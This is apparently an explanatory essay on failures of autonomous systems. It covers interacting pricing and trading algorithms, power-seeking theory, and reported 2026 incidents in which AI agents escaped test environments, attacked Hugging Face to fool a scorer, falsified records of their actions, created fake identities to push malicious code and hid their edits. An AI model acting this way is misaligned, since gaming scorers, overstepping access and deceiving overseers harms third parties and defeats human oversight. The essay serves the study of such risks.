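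The most dependable improvement may be to limit what people delegate. Supervisors have fewer problems to counter if an agent works on a copy of a database that it can damage without consequences, has a spending cap or can't delete files. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files within a project without a check, partly because users can review the changes afterwards. It also stops the agent and calls in the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. Limits like these work even when nobody is paying attention, provided the system doesn't find a way around them. But they make agents less useful. For example, a shop's agent that needs permission for every large order may miss a bargain while the owner is asleep.

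## What happens when autonomous systems change each other's environment

In an open environment, much of what an autonomous system encounters may be the work of other autonomous systems. These systems react to one another, so each one's environment changes as the others act. Two systems that are safe alone may therefore be unsafe together, even if both are very simple, but a spending cap or a supervisor usually covers only one system at a time.

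### A textbook for $23 million

In 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon. According to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011), used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Eisen kept checking and worked out the cause, which Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* quotes him explaining. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

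0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

which is an increase of about 27%.

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
| 1 | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| 2 | $2.78 million | $3.54 million |
| 5 | $5.68 million | $7.22 million |
| 10 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

The reported prices fit these rules closely. After two rounds, the calculated price is within a dollar of the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen recorded. According to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), he watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, which matches ten rounds at one a day. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that the price reached $23,698,655.93 on the last day, when profnath noticed.

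Each rule made sense for the seller that used it. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen, quoted by Lu in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and was relying on its better customer ratings. It would have to buy a copy to fill any order, so it had to charge considerably more than profnath. If the other seller's price had been fixed, either program would have set its own price once and left it unchanged.

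The trouble came from the product of the two multipliers, which neither seller could calculate from its own rule alone. If the multipliers are a and b, a starting price p becomes p(ab)ⁿ after n rounds. Prices rise without limit if ab is greater than 1 and fall towards zero if it is less. If bordeebook had used 1.001 instead, prices would have fallen slowly.

Nobody seems to have been hurt, and a price ceiling in either program would have ended the climb. The sellers could have set one without foreseeing this particular loop. But the loop was slow because each program checked prices only once a day. If they had checked every second, the ten rounds would have taken about ten seconds.

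Feedback between programs is harder to notice when it doesn't produce absurd prices. The World Economic Forum's *Forget about 'killer robots'* describes programs on Wikipedia that undid each other's edits for several years without anyone noticing. All of them were meant to improve the encyclopaedia, but different people ran them without coordinating. The programs cooperated much better on the German Wikipedia than on the Portuguese one, although the rules and technology were similar, and the researchers attributed this to differences between the people running them. Like the booksellers' programs, these had very little autonomy, so this kind of feedback does not depend on AI.

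### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The US stock market's flash crash was a faster and far more expensive case. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and securities markets. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces its summary.

Share prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size, for which the company used people as well as programs that considered the price,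 had taken more than five hours.

The crash then developed in several steps:

1. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly but seldom hold much, bought some of the contracts. By 2:41 they had begun selling them again.
2. Trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb, because many of the same contracts were changing hands repeatedly. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
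3. Other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold the corresponding shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
4. Many firms' systems paused automatically because prices had moved so far. Some firms then withdrew, which left fewer buyers for individual shares.

The second step contained a loop much like the booksellers'. If trading rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program that targets 9% of trading volume will raise its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if no new buyers have arrived. The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only remaining offers were placeholders that nobody expected to be used. Most prices had recovered by about 3:00 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from earlier prices.

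The firms' pauses are the clearest example of how individually safe actions can be unsafe in combination. A firm that stops trading when prices look wrong protects itself and gives its staff time to investigate, but when many firms stop at once, the market loses the buyers it needs to recover.

### The dispute over what automated traders caused

In *The Flash Crash* (2010, revised 2014), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash of 6 May 2010 but made it worse. When prices are about to fall, these traders sell to the last buyers at the old price before slower traders can. This makes prices change only milliseconds sooner on a calm day, but it intensified the fall during the crash.

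The 2017 version of *The Flash Crash* compares the day of the crash with the three days before it. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency accounts among more than 15,000. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. When prices collapsed, the relationship between holdings and price changes shifted significantly for slower market makers but not for the high-frequency accounts. The high-frequency programs seem to have traded roughly as usual, in conditions where that was more harmful. Inspecting their behaviour on the previous three days would probably not have revealed the danger.

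In 2015 the US government alleged that Navinder Sarao, a London trader, had helped cause the crash by placing large orders he never meant to fulfil. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every order in the E-Mini market by the millisecond and found this highly unlikely. They agreed with the regulators that the large sale, in an already unsettled market, was enough to explain the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, suggest that the links between exchanges broke down. Traders normally keep prices aligned by buying a share where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, but INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash. The large seller then had to rely on buyers in one market.

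These explanations are partly compatible, and it may be impossible to determine how much each factor contributed. Aldrich and colleagues point out that nobody can rerun the day and that researchers lack access to the trading programs. This is a general problem with interacting systems. After the crash in Tempe, the NTSB could reconstruct the behaviour of one self-driving car from its own records, but in a market the relevant records and programs belong to many competing firms.

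### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The booksellers' programs and the fund's selling program followed fixed rules. Learning systems can also adapt to each other, which makes the outcome harder to foresee. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. In their basic set-up, two firms sell similar products and repeatedly set their prices simultaneously. Each firm's algorithm remembers recent prices and learns by trial and error which price to set next.

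The algorithms used a method called Q-learning. For every situation s (the recent prices) and action a (the next price), the algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the profit it can expect from now on. After each round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × best Q in the next situation]

Here π is the profit from that round, δ is the weight on future profits, and α is the weight on the new result. The algorithm usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random.

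Under certain conditions, this method is guaranteed to find the best policy for a single learner in an environment whose rules stay the same. The guarantee no longer holds with two learners, because each changes the environment in which the other is learning. Calvano and colleagues therefore had to run the simulation to find out what would happen, with 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions.

The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, though somewhat less than a monopolist would. Nobody had programmed them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices. They also learned to punish price cuts. If one algorithm cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level.

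Punishment keeps prices high by making undercutting less profitable than leaving the price alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each firm earns $10 a round at the high price. A firm that undercuts its rival earns $15 once, then $4 in each of two rounds of punishment, for a total of $23. It would have earned $30 over those three rounds by leaving its price alone. If the rival never reacted, undercutting would earn $45 over the same period, so the high price would not last.

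The punishment distinguishes collusion from a failure to learn what is profitable, which can also produce high prices. A firm would soon replace an algorithm that had failed to learn. Firms whose algorithms collude have no such reason to intervene, because collusion makes them money and only their customers lose. The booksellers, by contrast, could not sell anything until they fixed the problem. So the owners of autonomous systems that affect each other may not want to correct the result even if they notice it.

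The experiment is less conclusive about real markets. The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, although prices began to rise much earlier, and Calvano and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. Collusion weakened with more competitors but remained substantial with three or four. Automated pricing is common. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that more than a third of the sellers had already automated their prices in 2015. This finding does not show how many of the programs learn or whether any collude.

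### Predictions that change what they predict

A system that only makes predictions can still change its environment if someone acts on them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. For example, if a bank's model predicts that a borrower will default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. To the bank this looks like distribution shift, and the usual response is to retrain the model on the new data, but the retrained model changes the data again.

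Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on that model. Let G(θ) be the model that makes the smallest average error on D(θ). Repeated retraining then follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ)

and it stops changing anything when it reaches a fixed point, a model θ* for which

θ* = G(θ*)

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it makes the best predictions for the data it helped create. Retraining on that data would return the same model.

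Suppose, to take an invented case, that 2% of a bank's customers would default at the lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.6 points to the actual rate. If θ is the predicted default rate, G(θ) = 2 + 0.6θ. A bank that starts by predicting 2% will observe 3.2%, retrain, observe 3.92%, and gradually approach the fixed point of 5%. Now suppose the same customers borrow from a second bank with the same kind of model, so that the default rate is 2 + 0.6θ₁ + 0.6θ₂. If either bank left its model alone, the other's predictions would still settle down. If both start at 2% and keep retraining, they never do:

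| Times retrained | Predicted default rate with one bank | Predicted default rate with two banks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 64.3% |

Real banks would stop lending long before the tenth round, but the example shows how two models that would each be stable alone can be unstable together. The reason is the same as on Amazon. Each bank alone multiplies an error by 0.6, so it shrinks, but together they multiply it by 1.2, so it grows.

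Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges quickly to a stable model under three conditions. Roughly, a small change in the model must not change the data too much, the error must vary smoothly with the model's settings, and the error must curve upwards steeply enough around the best model. If any of these fails, retraining may never settle. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which is not true for a bank whose competitor keeps retraining.

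*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to other ways of learning. It proves that any algorithm converges to stability if it updates as data arrive and its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a method that slows retraining and prevents large jumps between models. Slower retraining would give the two banks more time to notice the problem but would not remove it, since their predictions would still rise at every step.

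Stability is also a weak standard of success. At 5%, the single bank's predictions are perfectly accurate, but its customers default two and a half times as often as they would at the lowest rate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to a stable model that has the highest possible error once its effect on the data is counted. An engineer who checked only whether the model still needed retraining could mistake this result for success.

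### Language-model agents that inherit each other's mistakes

AI agents built on language models affect each other through messages and shared files as well as prices. In Menon and colleagues' investment-fund tests, some models that kept to their goal when working alone drifted from it when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted. Testing each model by itself would have missed this, because the cause was a record that another model had written.

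Those tests covered only one handover at a time, so they show little about how often large groups of agents go wrong. But groups can do things that no single agent could, as when many of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Language models may also start colluding much sooner than Calvano and colleagues' algorithms did, because they have already been trained on text about price wars and cartels.

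Testing every combination of agents is impractical. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, and a hundred agents form 4,950 pairs. Most combinations are probably harmless, but a tester cannot easily tell in advance which ones are harmful.

### Normal accidents and the case against them

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such failures in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling lets a failure spread from one part to another before anyone can step in. By "normal" he meant that such accidents follow from how the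 system is built, not that they are frequent.

Perrow thought both properties had to be present. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely spreads to the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers understand how it can fail. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. He also warned that safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts that interact, as the trading firms' automatic pauses did in 2010.

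The legal scholar Matthijs Maas applied the theory to AI in 2018, arguing that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are hard to understand and often closely connected to other systems. The theory fits the flash crash well but the $23 million textbook less well, since that loop was simple and people had ten days to stop it. For AI agents, coupling depends largely on how people use them. It is loose if an agent's message waits overnight for a person to read it, and tight if another agent acts on the message within a second.

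Research on highly reliable organisations challenges Perrow's pessimism. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous operations, and found remarkably few serious accidents. Perrow had argued that no organisation could handle both complexity and tight coupling, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their judgment while tight coupling requires strict central control. The Berkeley researchers found that crews followed the chain of command in routine work, but in an emergency the person who knew most about the problem could take charge, whatever their rank. Crews also trained constantly and took small errors seriously.

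Perrow's defenders reply that a good record may be partly luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan, for example, found a history of alarming near misses in the control of American nuclear weapons. Neither side can easily prove its case, since even a dangerous system can go a decade without an accident. But the Berkeley research at least shows that people can run complex, tightly coupled systems well for long periods. Its findings are harder to apply to AI agents from competing companies, which have no common commander or joint drills, and whose developers replace them every few months.

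### How trading halts break the loop

At 2:45:28 p.m. on the day of the flash crash, the Chicago exchange that lists the E-Mini automatically paused trading in it for five seconds. The exchange does this when a chain of orders would push the price beyond a set range. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades go through. The exchange then sets a new starting price through an auction. When trading resumed, the E-Mini stabilized and soon began to recover, although the fund's program continued to sell until about 2:51.

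The recovery suggests that the loop, and not the sale alone, was keeping prices down, but it does not quite prove that the halt was responsible. Aldrich and colleagues found that some trades were being reported late, and that the market began to recover immediately after these reports were first labeled as delayed. They leave open whether the halt, the labels or both caused the recovery.

When one firm pauses alone, the others must trade with fewer buyers, whereas a halt at the exchange stops everyone at once and gives buyers a chance to return before the next trade. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended more use of short halts with coordinated reopenings for this reason, and after the crash the SEC introduced trading halts for every share in the S&P 500. Such a halt does not require anyone to understand the cause of the trouble or react within seconds, which people watching a fast market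 often cannot do.

Halts work best when all interactions pass through one place and trouble shows up as a sudden change in a number. Amazon could have capped or frozen the price of the fly textbook on its own site. Collusion between pricing algorithms would not set off a halt, because the prices rise gradually and then stay there. Agents on the open internet interact through many companies' services, so no single company can stop them all at once.

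## When a system works around the limits set for it

Spending caps, approval requirements and trading halts work only if the system complies with them. A program with fixed rules will comply unless something breaks. But a system that searches for ways to reach a goal may work around a restriction as it would any other obstacle.

People often want a system to work around whatever blocks it. A delivery agent that finds a detour around a blocked road is doing its job. But the agent has to distinguish an accidental obstacle, such as a fallen tree, from a deliberate limit, such as a locked gate, and nothing in the goal "deliver the parcel" helps it do so.

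### From accidents to search

The makers of a goal-directed system may have to plan for it as they would for a burglar, even though they meant to build a tool, because it might look for a way around the limits they set. An engineer can calculate where a dam must be strongest because the pressure on the wall depends on the water's depth, and the water won't search for another way through if she seals a crack. A burglar who finds one door locked might try another, so people who protect buildings against burglars plan differently from people who protect them against floods.

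Extra barriers are much less useful against an agent searching for a way through than against accidents. Suppose harm requires two barriers to fail, and each fails on one attempt in 100. If the failures are accidental and independent, both barriers will fail together once in 10,000 attempts on average. An agent that keeps trying, and doesn't have to pass the first barrier again each time it fails at the second, needs an average of 100 attempts to pass the first and 100 more to pass the second. The second barrier makes an accident 100 times rarer but only doubles the agent's work. Agents that share their discoveries can also divide that work.

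None of this requires ill will. Let p be an agent's chance of completing a task within its limits, q its chance if it breaks them, and c the cost it has learned to attach to breaking them, on a scale where success is worth 1. An agent that chooses by expected score will break the limits when

q − c > p

For an employee, c is usually large because it includes dismissal, prosecution and shame. For an AI system whose training rewarded only success, c may be close to zero. If the task is also impossible within the limits, p is zero, so any forbidden route with some chance of success scores better than giving up.

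### The argument for instrumental goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, improve their own abilities and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to be present unless somebody counteracted them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He expected a wide range of intelligent agents to pursue certain instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, because these raise the chance of achieving almost any other goal.

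Stuart Russell, co-author of the AI textbook discussed earlier, gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. As a remedy, Russell and his collaborators proposed making the machine uncertain about what its owner wants. It then has a reason to let the owner switch it off, because the owner's decision to do so is evidence that it was doing the wrong thing.

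The argument applies only if the agent plans far enough ahead for a shutdown to matter, knows that a shutdown is possible, and can do something about it. Its goal also must not include anything that outweighs the advantage of staying on. A chess program fails most of these conditions, since none of its moves can affect the power supply. An agent on the open internet has many more ways to acquire resources or avoid interference, and an agent that works alone for days has more time to use them.

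### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Alexander Turner and colleagues express part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They measure an agent's power in a given state by how well it could do from there, on average, across many possible reward functions. An agent therefore usually has more power in a state with many options than in one with few.

In a simplified example, a robot is standing at a junction. If it turns left, somebody switches it off for good. If it turns right, it can choose any of three rooms and stay there. Its reward depends only on where it ends up, and each of the four final states has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the four states. In 6 of them, being switched off has the highest reward, and in the other 18 the robot does better by turning right. With n rooms, the share of assignments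 that favour staying on is n/(n + 1), or 99% for 99 rooms.

The theorem applies the same kind of counting to more complicated worlds. It shows that, for most reward functions, the optimal choice keeps more options available. "Most" refers to the different ways of distributing the same rewards among the states. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agent always acts optimally for its reward function.
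- Its world has a finite number of states, and the agent knows how each action affects them.
- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, as the three rooms contain a match for the single switched-off state.
- For the result about final states, the agent cares about its average reward in the long run, not about what it gets along the way.

The theorem does not show that most systems people build will seek power. Designers don't pick reward functions at random, and a designer who gave the switched-off state the highest reward would get a robot that turns left. Trained systems also don't always act optimally, and some, like the agents in the game CoinRun, don't even pursue the reward they were trained on. Turner has since warned against using the theorem to predict how trained systems will behave.

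Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to close part of this gap in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023). They assume that a trained agent learns some goal that fits the rewards it received in training. Those rewards don't determine the value of unfamiliar states, so many of these goals assign high values to states the agent could reach only by staying on. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that such an agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result still depends on the agent having a goal and pursuing it well.

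### Gallow's and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined a rational agent with randomly selected desires and asked which choices it would be more likely to make. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged, or give it more options later. He found no bias towards anything else on the list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that rationality alone gives at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of a catastrophe.

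A defender of Bostrom can reply that no company will give an agent random desires. Companies train agents on long tasks in which money, information and access to computers help, so the agents may learn to seek these things much more strongly than Gallow's calculation suggests. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument, because the tendency would then come from the tasks and rewards that developers choose. Developers can change these, and only experiments could show how strong the tendency is.

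David Thorstad, another philosopher, has criticized power-seeking theorems in a series of blog posts and in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024). He accepts that some means may help with many goals, but argues that this doesn't show that capable agents will pursue those means, let alone pursue them far enough to disempower humanity. For example, a robot that turns right at the junction keeps its own options open without reducing anyone else's.

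Thorstad is right that no theorem derives the end of human control from the robot example. But an agent can be very hard to supervise without seeking control of the world, if it pursues access it shouldn't have against limits that people rely on. Whether agents do this is an empirical question, and a lot of evidence on it emerged in 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them with reduced safeguards, in environments meant to isolate them from the internet and usually from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents were messaging each other and reaching the internet by 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some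 private data, along with credentials for its internal messaging platform.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. By then the agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported that its products and customer data were unaffected.

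METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, expected to find that a few agents had broken out. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) recounts that she and her colleagues instead found about 1,200 agents communicating without permission, about 700 of which worked together on the attack. The agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in less than a week.

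The agents' reasons fit the argument for instrumental goals fairly well. Most of them had already found the answers to their tasks by cheating, but they had concluded from published descriptions of the test that the automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for more information about the scorer so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group.

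Self-preservation, the best-known item on Omohundro's list, was much less evident. The investigators found agents that volunteered for risky experiments to help the others, and some of these ended their own runs early. This is consistent with the theory, since survival is only worth pursuing if it helps to achieve the goal. But it shows that the list alone isn't enough to predict an agent's behaviour.

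The agents also disagreed about what was acceptable. Some refused to take part after they recognized that the others were breaking into real systems. One noted that it should not harm infrastructure outside its task, and waited. When another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, it treated the message as authorization and continued.

It was unclear at first whether the agents had tried to deceive anyone. On 22 July, Fortune (2026) reported an assessment that the incident showed no sign of scheming or of attempts to mislead users. The August investigation found that agents had falsified records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but a human investigator would have to rely on the same records.

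### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. In each, it had mistakenly connected models to the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hindustan Times summarizes what happened:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed another organization's system and read a user's personal information, after its attempts to abort had failed.
- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional target but got into a real business with a similar name, where it copied data about users and erased some records.
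- A model that Anthropic used only for internal research broke into accounts that had nothing to do with its task, then withdrew.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems installed.

The first three disclosures came on 30 July and covered evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An autonomous system can do a lot of damage without trying to get around a limit. The Opus 4.7 case looks more like mistaken identity than such an attempt, since the model was attacking either its assigned target or something with a similar name.

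Outsiders discovered some of the other incidents. In September, researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The agents had been using the wiki to exchange messages while working on their tasks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then admitted it had not disclosed the episode publicly.

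Later that month, news outlets reported that OpenAI's agents had hacked websites of the Australian government and the US Department of Education. In response, the security firm Asymmetric Security began investigating. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the firm traced the agents' activity to 55 websites between March and 20 September, including the FBI's crime data site and the Mayo Clinic's. Most of the data was public, but the agents had also tried to create accounts and find files that the sites' owners had exposed by accident.

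The evidence about other companies is thinner. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* mentions an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit that involved Google's Gemini agents. It also describes tests by NewCore, which sells security for AI agents. Two xAI agents made 31 attempts in five days to get into applications on employees' accounts but obtained no data. One agent's owner had told it four times not to act on its own. NewCore has a commercial interest in such findings, but if the account is accurate, a clear instruction did not stop the agent.

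OpenAI disclosed a very different case on 18 November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*, reports that it occurred on 17 October, in a training run with an internal research model. The agent's task was to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, it replaced its record of the work with a summary, a routine step when the record grows too long. The summary was accurate, but the agent then began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. It eventually wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorized address. It never ran them, and OpenAI's automated monitoring found them.

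Secretly copying emails would not have helped the agent with a fitness document, so instrumental goals don't explain this case. OpenAI suspects the behavior was a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but it is not sure. The agent seems to have lost track of its task, like the investment-fund agents that drifted from their goals, but what it did next would have looked like spying to anyone who found the scripts.

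Nobody knows how common such incidents are. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks reports of them, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times. The count depends on what people notice and report, and both the number of agents in use and the press's interest in them grew during the year.

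### The UK government's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had an incident in the same month. This incident provides better evidence about frequency than most of the others because AISI published the number of runs. According to its technical report, which Willison quotes, the unsanctioned activity took place from 25 to 28 July, during a set of 122 runs on two cybersecurity challenges. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that the runs involved seven models. AISI identified 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

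In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to win their approval. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI stopped the tests after general monitoring detected unusual network traffic.

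The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters to find out what they can do. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. AISI acknowledges in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour.

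The 10 runs out of 122, or about 8%, come from agents that had been told to attack something and had fewer safeguards than customers' agents have, so they do not show how often an agent would do such things in an office. But AISI did not ask for fake identities, and it was surprised by how much the agents did on their own initiative.

### Whether these were "rogue" agents

Russell told the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. His main example was OpenAI, which he said had lost control of a large part of its computing infrastructure. He warned that such events could easily happen in financial markets too.

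By Scherer's definition, this was a local loss of control. For about a week, the people responsible for the agents could not direct or correct them because they did not know what the agents were doing. Once OpenAI noticed, it began stopping the runs. The control loop failed mainly at its first step, sensing. The loss of control could have been shorter, since OpenAI admits that in late May an internal team had seen agents sending messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the first security problems in July did not understand what the team's observations meant.

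Others object to the language of escape and rebellion. Glyn Moody, writing for Techdirt, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and obscures important issues. The security expert Bruce Schneier compares AI agents to dogs. If a dog bites someone, its owner is responsible and can't use the excuse that the dog went rogue. Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, according to Pinsent Masons. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved.

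There is a lot of evidence that human choices mattered. OpenAI's own findings are the most detailed:

- None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group.
- Agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a later test when they had the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT.
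- The company had not applied its monitoring of the models' reasoning to these evaluations. The current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

The inequality at the start of this section predicts the first finding, because p is zero for a task that cannot be solved legitimately.

Human choices explain why the agents had an opportunity, but not why they took it. In AISI's test, one model accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, so the permissive settings can't be the whole explanation unless that model also had most of the runs. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the limits of the environment had become more frequent during an earlier training run, and that the training had reinforced them. The agents were doing more of what their training had rewarded, which is another reason "rogue" is misleading, since the word suggests that they had turned against that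 training.

The two accounts are compatible, and one can blame a company for losing control of its agents. California did so in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. It argues that every major developer faces such risks and that the suit singles it out, according to Inc. Russia.

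The more important question for the future is how much companies can achieve by configuring agents better. If these incidents were mostly due to missing instructions and disconnected monitors, companies can prevent many of them fairly cheaply. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is encouraging. But instructions have the same weakness as the delivery robot's rules, because nobody can list everything an agent should not do on the open internet. Isolation is more dependable, but it can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment the company had tested.

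### What the research evidence supports

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026). They focused on active loss of control, in which a system resists or evades human oversight, and left out the passive kind. They used earlier writing on the subject to list eight properties that could contribute to active loss of control. Some studies cover more than one property, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 19.

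| Property | What it means | Assessments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without direction | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing an unintended goal | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Scoring well in ways the designer did not intend | 2 | Weakly plausible |
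| Self-preservation | Resisting being shut down | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing its own circumstances and using that knowledge | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in order to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible |

Three of the researchers rated each study on whether the experiment measures the property, whether it covers all important aspects of the property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. The possible ratings were "reasonable", "caution" and "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative. Mostly "caution" ratings made it weakly plausible, or weakly implausible if the study found evidence against the property. Evidence needed mostly "reasonable" ratings to count as highly plausible or implausible. The researchers then combined the studies of each property.

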